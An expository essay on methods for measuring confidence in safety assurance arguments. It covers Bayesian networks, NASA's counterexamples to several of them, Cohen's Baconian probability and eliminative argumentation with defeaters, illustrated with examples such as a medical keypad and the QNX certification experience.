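Littlewood and Wright used a Bayesian network to examine a two-legged argument in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (2007). A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing direct dependence and a table of conditional probabilities for each quantity. Bayes' theorem then gives the effect of new evidence on everything else in the diagram.

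One leg consisted of failure-free tests and the other of a formal verification that the program matched its specification. The testing leg assumed that the "oracle", the means of judging whether the system responded correctly to each test, was correct. The verification leg assumed that the specification was correct. Littlewood and Wright allowed these two assumptions to be related, since people who misunderstand what a system should do may write both a bad specification and a bad oracle.

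In a favourable example, each leg alone left 12% doubt that the pfd was below 0.001. Together they left 4.5%, an improvement, but not as large as the drop to 1.4% that multiplying the two doubts would give. In another example, the assessor was 80% confident in the specification and 80% confident in the oracle, but thought that if one was wrong the other was fairly likely to be wrong too. Verification alone left 12% doubt, testing alone left 7.4%, and both together left 6.2%, so adding verification to testing reduced the doubt very little.

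Littlewood and Wright also searched for beliefs that produce surprising results and found a case in which favourable evidence from a second leg of the argument reduced confidence.

| Evidence | Confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 |
|---|---|
| None | 80.01% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% |
| 10,006 failure-free tests | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Each leg was encouraging by itself, but adding a successful verification to the tests raised doubt from 0.04% to about 3.3%. The assessor in this example was almost certain that the specification was correct, but gave a system built to a correct specification only about a 1% chance of being fault-free. Verification against a correct specification would almost always catch a fault, so a pass was unlikely. The model used the conservative assumption that every system would pass verification against an incorrect specification. A pass was therefore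 roughly a hundred times more likely if the specification was wrong, and it raised the assessor's belief that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification also made a wrong oracle very likely, and the 10,006 successful tests meant little if the oracle was wrong.

Successful tests can reduce confidence for a similar reason. With another set of beliefs, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%, because such a long run suggested that the oracle was missing failures. This cannot happen in the model if the claim is that the system never fails, since every test without a failure then supports the claim.

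Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs behind the verification example, and they take no position on how often such reversals happen in practice. But the examples show that another successful leg doesn't always help. They also made Littlewood and Wright wary of entering numbers into software and reading off the answer, which is how these networks are usually used. They think that if they hadn't worked directly with the formulas, they would have struggled to explain the reversals or might not have noticed them.

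Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a network for any step whose sub-claims depend on each other in complicated ways, and their simpler rules for other steps. Someone has to build the network by hand, because a diagram of an argument shows which claims support others but not which doubts share a cause. Bloomfield and Rushby built one for a testing argument, using probabilities they describe as "plucked from the air". It revealed the unexamined oracle as a weak point and gave a reason to check whether the specification was clear enough to test against. A network with invented numbers can therefore help engineers decide what to investigate, even if nobody should rely on its final percentage.

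### Leaving some belief uncommitted

A single probability does not distinguish between an assessor who has no evidence and one who has plenty of conflicting evidence. Both might say 50%. Dempster-Shafer theory, developed for combining uncertain evidence, lets an assessor leave some belief unassigned. A related system called Subjective Logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

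belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no evidence, uncertainty is 1. With 49 pieces on each side, belief and disbelief are both 0.49 and uncertainty is only 0.02.

This records what the assessor knows more clearly, but the problem of combining confidence remains. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses one operation for sub-claims that must all be true, another for independent evidence about the same claim and a third for dependent evidence. The assessor still has to judge which relation holds. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such methods may be plausible for weighing evidence, but not for the reasoning built on that evidence. They think the methods use a single calculation to assess both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is.

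### The NASA counterexamples

By 2016, researchers had proposed many ways of calculating confidence in a whole argument, usually with one worked example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve of them. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages.

Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each method's published example. They then changed the example so that the right answer was fairly obvious, keeping the proposers' own weights and combination rules wherever possible to avoid the objection that they had misused the method. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve methods. They could not test the other three this way because two had no worked example they could replicate and the third's example did not lend itself to a fair variation.

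With six of the methods, good evidence about one thing can obscure bad evidence about another. In one example, engineers had to show that they had dealt with 21 hazards. Graydon and Holloway supposed that the proof for one hazard was worthless because someone had entered its premises incorrectly. The calculated support for the safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. Even when operating history showed one hazard occurring far more often than permitted, support was 0.777.

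The results of three methods depended on how the analysts chose to count hazards. On a scale from −2 to 2, one method gave a rating of 1.85, or "strongly satisfied", to a system with ten hazards and evidence that one of them was not controlled. When the analysts described nine of the ten as a single hazard, the rating fell to 1.25, even though the system and the evidence had not changed.

In the most striking case, Graydon and Holloway used a Bayesian network for the claim that a system was safe because engineers had eliminated its hazards, and changed only the confidence that the list of hazards was complete. For the same inputs, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule multiplies the 90% confidence that engineers had eliminated the listed hazards by the confidence that the list was complete. The last column of the table shows the results of this rule.

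| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence in safety, original network | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

An assessor who was almost certain that the list was missing something would still have been 86% confident in the system. This is because the network's conditional probabilities, which its designers called "very arbitrary", gave the premises at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list was incomplete. Doubt about the list therefore could not lower confidence in the system below 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

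A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong but doesn't show how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still be more accurate on average than the alternatives, but they say its proposers have to demonstrate this. Only two of the twelve methods came with an empirical assessment. In one, 31 master's students judged short arguments, and the method's results differed from theirs by roughly one category on a verbal scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the method's parameters. The other assessment collected opinions of the method and didn't test its accuracy. Of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation, 13 agreed that the approach would make assessments more accurate.

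### What the reply answers

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the counterexamples do not affect their own method, which is newer than the twelve. Their main reason is that Assurance 2.0, their approach to building and judging safety cases, requires assessors to establish that an argument is sound before calculating anything. Assessors would have to reject an argument with one worthless proof among 21, or with a hazard list that almost certainly omits something, so they would never calculate the misleading average.

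This is a good answer to the extreme cases, but the protection comes from the earlier judgement, not the calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many. Suppose an assessor accepts 20 sub-claims as true, but is 99% confident in 19 of them and only 70% confident in the last. An equal partition gives a combined confidence of 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assigning probabilities will draw attention to the weak claim, which is true if someone looks at the individual figures, but the weakness isn't visible in the combined figure.

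Their rule correctly lowers confidence in safety when confidence in the hazard list falls, but it may lower it too far. A system with an incomplete hazard list can still be safe if the missing hazards happen not to matter, and the multiplication does not account for that possibility. The 0.09% is better understood as the amount of confidence the argument supports than as the probability that the system is safe.

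Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on counting hazards is weaker. With two sub-claims at 95% and 50%, equal weights give an average of 72.5%. If engineers split the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived and say that confidence in each smaller claim would be lower, as it would be if someone divided one test campaign into ten. That works for test campaigns, but engineers could control ten narrowly defined hazards just as well as one broad hazard. Their weighted rule offers a better solution. If the ten new claims share the original claim's weight of one half, the result stays at 72.5%, though an assessor who uses equal weights by default loses this protection.

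Graydon and Holloway warned that answering counterexamples by declaring the inputs unreasonable risks the "No True Scotsman" fallacy of redefining a category to exclude every awkward case. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly avoid this because they require a sound argument as part of the method, rather than adding the condition only when a result looks bad. But the more counterexamples this condition rules out, the more the method depends on assessors recognising unsound arguments, and Bloomfield and Rushby do not measure in their reply how reliably assessors can do this.

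Bloomfield and Rushby's method also lacks the validation that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Graydon and Holloway proposed checking whether different people applying a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence later have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby use worked examples to show that their rules give reasonable answers, but Graydon and Holloway found that kind of support insufficient in the earlier proposals.

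In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) found similar scepticism among practitioners about reducing a nuanced assessment to a number. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this, but hope that simple calculations will be easier to accept when used alongside other kinds of review. They suggest using the results to compare arguments and to decide where more effort would be worthwhile.

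Those uses need much less accuracy than a decision about acceptable risk. Barrett and colleagues note that in earlier work Bloomfield and Rushby attached little significance to the absolute confidence calculated for higher-level claims and advised using it only for comparison. But their newer report also proposes estimating total risk as:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. The formula needs a specific number for P. If R₂ is a thousand times R₁, changing P from 99% to 95% raises the estimated risk almost fivefold. Choosing a different rule for combining the same evidence can easily change P by that much.

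## Baconian probability as a grade of support

Most of the methods described so far express confidence as an ordinary probability, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called "Pascalian" after Blaise Pascal. In *The Probable and the Provable*, Cohen (1977) defended a second kind, which he called "Baconian" after Francis Bacon. A Baconian probability is a grade, written i|n, that shows how far a claim has survived a series of increasingly demanding tests.

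### Bacon's objection to counting instances

In *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon described how to find general rules of nature from observations. To study heat, an investigator compiles three tables. The first lists hot things, such as the summer sun's rays and lightning. The second lists things that closely resemble these but are not hot, and the third lists cases in which the amount of heat varies. The investigator then looks for a feature that is always present with heat, always absent without it, and always increases and decreases with it.

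Bacon had a low opinion of induction that merely lists favourable cases, because it reaches conclusions from too few facts. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) explains that Bacon thought support for a general rule grows with the number of relevant circumstances in which it holds, and that a single counterexample defeats the rule. Bacon also intended to establish degrees of certainty, but he never wrote the volume that would have defined his induction more precisely.

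### Cohen's method of relevant variables

Cohen supplied the missing grades and illustrated them with Karl von Frisch's experiments on honeybees. Scientific American's *Inside the Wonderful World of Bee Cognition* credits von Frisch with first showing that honeybees have colour vision. He placed a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether bees returned to it. Bees that returned could have recognised the colour, but they could also have followed a smell or recognised a shape, so he varied these features too.

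Cohen's method has four steps:

1. List the variables that matter in the field. A variable belongs on the list if changing it is enough to falsify at least one generalisation of the kind under study.
2. Rank the variables by their power to falsify, judging from experience, with the most powerful first.
3. Design cumulative tests. The first test varies the first variable, the second test varies the first two variables together, and so on.
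4. Grade the claim i|n, where i is the last test it passed and n is the number of tests.

Suppose the list for bees is smell, position and shape, in that order. If the bees still find the blue card when its smell and position change, but not when its shape changes as well, the claim that they recognise colour has grade 2|3. The tests grow quickly. If each variable has three settings, the first test covers three conditions, the second nine and the third 27.

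Because the tests are cumulative, a claim with grade 2|3 has passed every test that a claim with grade 1|3 has passed, and one more. Putting the variables in a poor order makes testing less efficient, but comparisons remain valid as long as every claim is given the same tests in the same order.

Repeating a test can lower the grade by showing that an earlier result was wrong, but it can never raise it, because no number of repetitions shows that a claim holds in a new kind of circumstance. Schum (2005) says in *Thoughts About a Science of Evidence* that repetition only increases confidence in the result of that one test.

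The philosopher Isaac Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*, counts tests slightly differently. He treats an initial check under normal conditions, with nothing varied, as the first test, so passing it gives a grade of 1|n. The examples here follow Graydon's version, in which passing that check does not raise the grade.

A claim also keeps its grade when it fails the next test, because it may still be true in the conditions that the earlier tests covered. A positive grade therefore doesn't imply that the claim is true as stated. The claim about bees failed the third test, but its grade is still 2|3, the same as if nobody had run that test.

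### The rules for grades

A conclusion drawn from a generalisation has the same grade as the generalisation. If "the system shuts the plant down whenever the temperature passes 500 degrees" has grade 2|4, then on a day when the temperature passes 500, "the system will shut the plant down" also has a Baconian probability of 2|4. Baconian probabilities follow different rules from Pascalian ones.

| | Pascalian probability | Baconian probability |
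|---|---|---|
| Meaning of zero | The claim is certainly false | The evidence gives the claim no support |
| A claim and its negation | Their probabilities add up to 1 | If one has a positive grade, the other has zero; both may have zero |
| Two claims together | The probability of one, multiplied by that of the other given the first | The lower of the two grades |
| Size of differences | 0.8 is twice 0.4 | Grade 4 is higher than grade 2, by no stated amount |

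New tests can raise a claim's Baconian probability from zero, whereas under Bayes' theorem a claim with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Cohen gave several reasons for treating i|n only as a rank, although it is written like a fraction. The step from grade 1 to grade 2 may involve a much more searching test than the step from 3 to 4. Counting variables would not solve this, because some matter more than others. For claims about birds' plumage, whether a bird is mating probably matters more than the temperature. Grades from different fields also cannot be compared, except at zero and at the maximum, because each field has its own list of variables.

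Schum, who extended Cohen's work, agreed that adding or multiplying these grades is meaningless. He allowed only two operations: judging whether one grade is at least as high as another, and chaining those judgments, so that if A is at least as high as B, and B is at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. Safety engineers later borrowed the i|n notation to count defeaters, and Graydon criticises this as a change of meaning.

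The rule that two claims together take the lower of their grades is similarly restricted. It applies only if both claims were graded on the same series of tests, or if one of them has a grade of zero or the maximum. Where the rule applies, it avoids the conjunction problem, because a hundred claims with grade 3|4 have a joint grade of 3|4. But if each of those claims has an independent 1% chance of being false, at least one is probably false, and the joint grade does not reflect that.

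Cohen used the same rules to answer the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg had posed in 1961. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If that is high enough to accept that a ticket will lose, then the same reasoning applies to every ticket, and we must accept that no ticket will win, which is false. Kyburg concluded that people need not accept everything that follows from the claims they accept. Cohen held that they must, and changed the measure of support instead. No test supports the claim that a particular ticket will lose, or the claim that it will win, so both have a Baconian probability of zero and it is sensible to suspend judgement. Baconian probability works for deciding what to accept, but anyone deciding what to pay for a ticket still needs to know that its chance of winning is one in a thousand.

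### Schum's witness

Cohen graded single inferences, mostly in science, though he also applied his theory to proof in court. Schum wanted to grade chains of inference about events that nobody can repeat. His main example is a witness who testifies that an event happened. Getting from the testimony to the event takes three steps, each with its own generalisation:

| Step | Generalisation | What could go wrong |
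|---|---|---|
| From what the witness says to what the witness believes | People report what they believe (veracity) | The witness is lying |
| From the belief to what the witness's senses registered | People believe their senses (objectivity) | The witness saw what they expected or wanted to see |
| From the senses to the event | Senses record events correctly (observation) | It was dark, or the witness has poor eyesight |

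Nobody can vary a witness's honesty as von Frisch varied a smell, so lawyers ask questions instead of running experiments. Schum searched more than fifty works on the law of evidence and found 24 questions that lawyers use to attack or support a witness's credibility. All of them concerned one or more of these three attributes.

Suppose there are eight questions about veracity, six about objectivity and five about observation, each set in a fixed order. Favourable answers to the first five veracity questions entitle a listener to accept, at grade 5|8, that the witness believes the testimony. The listener then takes that belief as given and grades the next step. If the other two grades are 3|6 and 4|5, the listener has left seven questions unanswered: three about veracity, three about objectivity and one about observation.

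Anyone who accepts the testimony at this point assumes that the seven missing answers would not have changed the conclusion. Schum calls this a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") assumption. The assumption grows with every step that has unanswered questions, which explains in Baconian terms why a longer chain gives weaker support.

Schum adds up unanswered questions, which seems to conflict with his own rule against arithmetic, and in earlier work he even combined the three stages into a single ratio. Graydon suggests reading these sums as an illustration of why a higher grade means more support, and keeping the three grades separate. One witness's testimony is then at least as well supported as another's if it ranks at least as high at every stage.

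A witness with 5|8, 3|6 and 4|5 therefore outranks one with 4|8, 3|6 and 2|5. A third witness with 7|8, 1|6 and 4|5 leaves seven questions unanswered, as the first does, but these rules cannot rank the two because the third has a higher grade for honesty and a lower one for objectivity. Keeping the grades separate avoids false precision but leaves many pairs of arguments unranked.

### Keynes's weight and the limits of repetition

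The economist John Maynard Keynes had already distinguished which way evidence points from how much of it there is, which he called its weight. Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, quote his description of weight as a balance between "the absolute amounts of relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance" and recommend Baconian methods for measuring it. Schum likewise says that Cohen's probabilities grade how complete the evidence is. The two ideas are close, but only a passed test can raise a Baconian grade, whereas unfavourable evidence also adds to Keynes's weight because it replaces ignorance with knowledge.

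The shutdown system shows the difference. Suppose the claim is that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001 in all the plant's operating conditions. Suppose also that engineers rank four relevant variables: power supply, speed of the temperature rise, sensor wear and weather. They test the system with 4,603 demands, all with normal power, a slow temperature rise, new sensors and mild weather, and it passes every one.

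| Evidence | Baconian grade | Keynes's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4,603 successes in one set of conditions | 0 of 4 | Low |
| 46,030 successes in the same conditions | 0 of 4 | Slightly higher |
| First two tests passed, others not run | 2 of 4 | Much higher |
| First test passed, second failed, others not run | 1 of 4 | Much higher |

The 4,603 successes justify 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001 in the conditions tested, but they provide almost no evidence about performance during a power cut. Cohen similarly distinguished the statistical confidence in a claim from its grade of support, which concerns whether the sample represents the whole population in the claim or only a special part of it. Greater confidence requires a larger sample, which takes time and money, but a higher grade requires different conditions, which may not be available at any price.

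The last row shows why a grade needs an explanation beside it. A system that passed the first test and was never tested further would also have grade 1 of 4, but an operator should treat it differently from one known to fail when the temperature rises quickly. Keynes's weight is higher for the system that failed, because engineers have examined more of the relevant evidence about it, but weight alone doesn't show that the evidence was unfavorable.

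### Whether ordinary probability can do the same work

The main Bayesian objection is that ordinary probability already gives more weight to varied tests, through the likelihood ratio. Repeating a test adds little when every rival explanation predicts the same result, so a varied test adds a lot if it is one where their predictions differ. Eagle (2023) argues more generally that probability theory can reconstruct many accepted rules of scientific method.

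Suppose the bees might be returning to the blue card because of its colour, smell or position. Before any tests, an investigator gives these explanations probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. If nothing changes between visits, all three predict that the bees will return, so repeated returns don't change the probabilities.

The investigator now changes the smell. Suppose bees return to the blue card 95% of the time if they are using colour or position, but only 5% of the time if they are using smell. If they return, the probability that they are using colour rises from 40% to 64%. Suppose the investigator then changes both smell and position, and bees using either one would return only 5% of the time. If the bees return again, the probability that they are using colour rises to 97%.

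This defeats any claim that probability cannot account for the value of variety. According to Levi, Cohen reviewed probabilistic accounts of it in a 1989 book and judged them inferior to his own method. Smokler, in *Assessing Inductive Logics Empirically*, attributes to Cohen the idea of choosing between theories of induction by asking which best accounts for an actual practice, such as scientific inference. The bee experiments don't decide between Cohen's theory and the probabilistic one on that test, because both explain why von Frisch varied the smell.

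A hypothesis can have a high probability even when many relevant questions have not been examined. Schum imagines a team that used Bayes' theorem to calculate a probability of 0.997 for one hypothesis and acted on it, with disastrous results because another hypothesis was true. Looking back, the team finds many relevant questions that it never tried to answer, including some it had known about at the time. By relying on the 0.997, it had in effect assumed that all the answers would be favourable.

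A Bayesian can respond by reserving some probability for untested explanations. Perhaps the bees respond to how dark the card is rather than to its colour. If the investigator gives this explanation an initial probability of 10% and reduces the others in proportion, the same two successful tests leave colour at 77% instead of 97%. Repeating those tests could never raise it above about 78%, because they do not distinguish colour from darkness.

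That is a reasonable way to handle the gap, but the 10% may be little more than a guess. The single figure of 77% also doesn't show whether the remaining doubt comes from a missing test or from mixed results in a complete set. A grade of 2|3 and its list of variables show that darkness is the next thing to test, without requiring a guess about how likely darkness is to matter. Schum concludes that the two approaches are compatible and that people will often need Bayes' theorem to assess the strength of the evidence they have and Baconian grades to assess how complete it is.

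Baconian grades measure completeness only against the variables someone has thought of. If nobody had considered the darkness of the card, the investigator would have reported a probability of 97% and a perfect Baconian grade of 2|2.

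## Counting eliminated defeaters in an engineering argument

Cohen's grades depend on an agreed list of relevant variables for each field. Engineers assessing a new system rarely have such a list, so in eliminative argumentation they list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the particular argument at hand. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out the idea in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and developed it over the next three years.

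If engineers identify n defeaters and show that i of them do not hold, the claim has a Baconian probability of i|n. As with Cohen's grades, a score of 0|n does not mean the claim is false. A score of n|n means the engineers have removed every doubt they identified.

*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt". By this definition, a successful test increases confidence only if it removes a specific doubt, so repeating a test that has already removed that doubt does not change the score.

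The method is partly a defence against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan, killing its crew. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the investigation's finding that everyone involved in the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Engineers who must argue that a system is unsafe are more likely to question such an assumption.

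### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it or the inference that connects them. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate this with an argument, adapted from Toulmin, that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Harry renounced British citizenship |
| Undermining | The evidence | Harry was actually born in London |
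| Undercutting | The inference | Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda |

Only the rebutting defeater would make the claim false. If Harry was born in London, the evidence is wrong, but he may still be British. If his parents were foreigners without legal settlement, he did not become a citizen by being born in Bermuda, but he could have become one later by living in the United Kingdom.

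In the safety case for the chemical plant's shutdown system, a valve that sticks open would be a rebutting defeater, incorrect calibration records would be an undermining one, and tests with unrealistic temperature patterns would be an undercutting one.

The kind of defeater affects what engineers should do if it turns out to be true. Better evidence can often deal with an undermining or undercutting defeater, but not with one that shows the claim is false. Goodenough and colleagues describe a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures. Its developers can repair it, or they can claim only that it works above freezing and tell users not to operate it in colder conditions.

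### The keypad example

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the method to a medical device with a keypad for entering settings. They draw the argument as a "confidence map", a diagram that shows the defeaters alongside the claims, evidence and inferences. The map's top claim is that the design deals adequately with entry errors caused by the keypad.

They first ask what would make this claim false and suggest three design faults. A user might press two keys at once, different users might interpret the markings differently, or one press might register twice. The argument must show that the markings are unambiguous and that the other two faults are acceptably unlikely. Even then, the inference to the top claim has an undercutting defeater, because the engineers may have missed a fourth design fault.

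Goodenough and colleagues then develop the claim that the markings are unambiguous. This claim would be in doubt if experts reviewing the design noticed an ambiguity, or if logs of keypad use showed errors caused by the markings. In the example, the review found no ambiguities and the logs showed no user errors. An ordinary safety case could stop here, but eliminative argumentation also requires the engineers to question both pieces of evidence and their own inferences from that evidence.

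| Evidence | Defeater | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | The experts reviewed an out-of-date design | Undermining | Eliminated |
| Design review | The review process was deficient | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| User logs | The logs are inaccurate | Undermining | Eliminated |
| User logs | There were too few trials to reveal every ambiguity | Undercutting | Eliminated |
| User logs | The users were not typical | Undercutting | Open |
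| User logs | The conditions of use were not typical | Undercutting | Open |

The score for the claim about the markings is therefore 4|6. The map for this claim contains eight defeaters, but only the six most specific count. These six replace the other two, which are general doubts that a review or the logs might reveal an ambiguity.

The engineers can use the two open defeaters to decide what to do next. If the trials included only experienced nurses in a quiet room, for example, the engineers could repeat the trials with new staff on a dark ward. They could not work this out from the score of 4|6 alone.

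To score a claim that rests on several sub-claims, engineers count each distinct defeater once, including any that apply to the inference from the sub-claims to the parent claim. For example, one sub-claim might score 4|6, with four of its six defeaters eliminated, and another 2|3. If they share no defeaters and the inference has one open defeater, the parent claim scores 6|10. If the second sub-claim's three defeaters are already among the first's six, the parent claim scores 4|7. Cohen's rule for combining claims took the lower of two grades rather than adding them.

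### When the search for doubts stops

Anyone can raise another doubt about almost any argument. In the keypad example, the engineers dismiss the doubt about the review process because the review followed accepted practice. Someone could ask how they know it did, and then question the answer. Goodenough and colleagues would stop raising doubts when a statement is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible.

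The argument's writers make this decision first, and a reviewer can challenge it. Graydon describes two markings that the 2015 version of the method uses to end a line of argument. "OK" on an inference means that it is true by definition and therefore has no undercutting defeaters. "Assumed OK" means that the writers think raising another doubt would be unproductive. The method has no fixed standard for what is credible or productive, so the result depends on the writers' judgement and on how strongly reviewers challenge it.

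### A count compared with a probability

Goodenough and colleagues use an example program made of four blocks of code to explain why they prefer a count. The claim is that no block contains an "egregious" error, meaning one that causes a failure every time the faulty code runs. One successful test runs blocks 1, 2 and 4.

If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error, the probability that the program has none is about 99.6% before the test and 99.9% after it. The score for the four rebutting defeaters, one per block, rises from 0|4 to 3|4. Goodenough and colleagues think the count gives a better idea of why the test should increase confidence.

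The comparison is a little unfair to probability, because the doubt falls by three quarters, from 0.4% to 0.1%. More importantly, their method identifies block 3 as untested. It also reveals three doubts about the test itself: the engineers may have misjudged whether it succeeded, used the wrong version of the program or recorded the wrong blocks as having run. The 99.9% figure is valid only if none of these happened. The full score, which includes these three open doubts and one inference that is true by definition, is only 4|8.

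Goodenough and colleagues accept that people also want to know how likely it is that a system is safe. They suggest putting the probability into the claim, as in "The system is safe with 99.99% probability", and listing reasons to doubt that claim.

### Graydon's criticism of the count

Graydon objects that counting eliminated defeaters no longer gives a Baconian probability as Cohen defined it, because defeaters have no fixed order and are not cumulative. A score of 2|3 can mean that engineers have eliminated any two of three defeaters. A claim with two minor defeaters eliminated can therefore score higher than a claim with one serious defeater eliminated, even if the second claim has better support.

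In Graydon's example, engineers use a test report to argue that software meets a safety requirement. One defeater is that they tested the wrong version of the software, which is a serious and familiar problem. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while someone was typing it, which is so unlikely to go unnoticed that some readers would find the defeater absurd. Eliminating either one gives the same score of 1|2.

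The problem also arises when every doubt is reasonable. Graydon reproduces a diagram from a 2015 report by Goodenough and colleagues whose claim is that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.001, with 99% confidence. The defeater is that the system might fail at least once in 4,603 random tests, and the diagram divides this into a failure in 4,100 tests or in 503 additional ones. If the 4,100 tests succeed and the others have not been run, the score is 1|2, and the tests alone justify about 98% confidence in the bound. If engineers instead ran the 503 tests first and they succeeded, the score would also be 1|2, but the tests would justify only about 40% confidence.

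The score can also change when the evidence and the gap in it stay the same. The four-block program has two possible paths, and the single successful test follows one of them. If engineers list one defeater for each path, the score is 1|2. If they list one for each block, it is 3|4. In both cases, only block 3 remains untested.

### How well the replies work

Goodenough and colleagues devised the example of paths and blocks themselves, as a warning against comparing scores from different arguments. In 2012 they recognised that some defeaters are more likely or more important than others, and said that the score should take this into account. By 2013 they considered this adjustment unnecessary. In a passage that Graydon quotes, they argue that a developer should leave out trivial defeaters, just as a developer would not add extremely unlikely and harmless hazards to a safety case only to take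 credit for removing them.

This deals with the corrupted test report, but someone still has to decide which doubts are trivial, and the score doesn't show that decision. Serious doubts can also differ in importance. In the keypad example, unrepresentative users may be a much greater concern than inaccurate logs, or the reverse, but each counts as one. Graydon adds that two honest analysts can divide the same uncertainty into different numbers of defeaters, so the problem can arise even when nobody is trying to inflate the score.

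Their other reply is that the number of remaining doubts matters more than the ratio. This works for the program, because 1|2 and 3|4 both leave one doubt. It also corrects a mistake in a later proposal by other researchers, described by Graydon, to convert these scores into a probability distribution. That proposal assigns higher confidence to 8|10 than to 4|5, although 8|10 leaves two doubts and 4|5 leaves one.

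But the number of remaining doubts also depends on how engineers divide them. If block 3 has five lines of code and the engineers list one defeater per line, the same gap becomes five remaining doubts. The reply is more convincing as advice to read the list of open defeaters and ignore the number. Goodenough and colleagues nearly say this when they recommend documenting the remaining doubts and deciding which are important enough for more work.

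Graydon accepts that the count could be useful if most defeaters in real arguments are similarly important, but he found no empirical evidence that they are. He recommends renaming the measure and warning readers that nobody has validated it. In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon had proposed an alternative that avoids the problem. Their method asks engineers to argue, without calculating a score, that they have identified the weaknesses in a safety argument and that the remaining ones are acceptable.

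### Defeaters that nobody has identified

Like Cohen's grades, a score includes only the doubts someone has thought of. If the keypad engineers had never wondered whether the users and conditions were typical, the claim about the markings would have scored 4|4, which Goodenough and colleagues call "total (Baconian) confidence". Thinking of these two problems lowers the score to 4|6, even though the keypad and the evidence are the same and the engineers now understand the risks better. A manager who rewards high scores would therefore discourage engineers from looking for doubts, which the method depends on them doing.

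Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can never identify every defeater, just as they are unlikely to identify every hazard. People may use a system in ways nobody imagined, or its environment may change. Goodenough's 2015 slides describe an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt, but for most systems, engineers cannot confirm that they have found them all.

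One response is to count possible incompleteness as a defeater. The keypad map includes the defeater that the engineers may have missed a relevant design fault. Similarly, a defeater for the four-block program is that the engineers may have missed a block. Software tools can list the blocks in a program, but no tool can list every way a person might misuse a keypad.

Diemert and colleagues point out that listing doubts replaces the question of whether the sub-claims fully support the top claim with the question "Have all doubts been identified?" They suggest answering this second question with a further argument. For example, engineers might list the ways a component can fail using failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic study of possible failures and their consequences. They could then argue that experienced people did the analysis and that its method makes omissions unlikely. Diemert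 and colleagues accept that some doubt would remain.

Searching for defeaters is a sensible way to investigate completeness, but the count is a poor record of the result. An hour of brainstorming and a year of systematic analysis might both leave one open defeater, "we may have missed something". The score is the same whether the engineers missed one problem or fifty, so a reviewer needs to know who searched, how they searched and what they found.

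### Experience at BlackBerry QNX

BlackBerry QNX sells an operating system for safety-critical products. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the company prepared safety cases for it in six different years between 2010 and 2016. Each time, engineers wrote one version in Goal Structuring Notation for external auditors and built a Bayesian network to convince the company's own safety engineers. All six cases satisfied the auditors.

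For its 2018 certification, QNX added defeaters to Goal Structuring Notation and stopped building the separate network. The engineers found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. They could fix some immediately, but others required gradual changes to the company's processes. These led to thirteen requests to the certification body. In each, QNX admitted a departure from the automotive safety standard and gave a plan to correct it.

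One problem concerned QNX's rule that programmers publish static analysis results whenever they submitted a code change for review. In earlier years, the safety engineers had asked whether programmers followed this rule. The programmers said they did, and a random check of reviews supported this. When asked instead whether they could think of a time the rule was not followed, some programmers said that people did not always publish new results after revising their code. This had worried them for some time, but it had not seemed serious enough to report.

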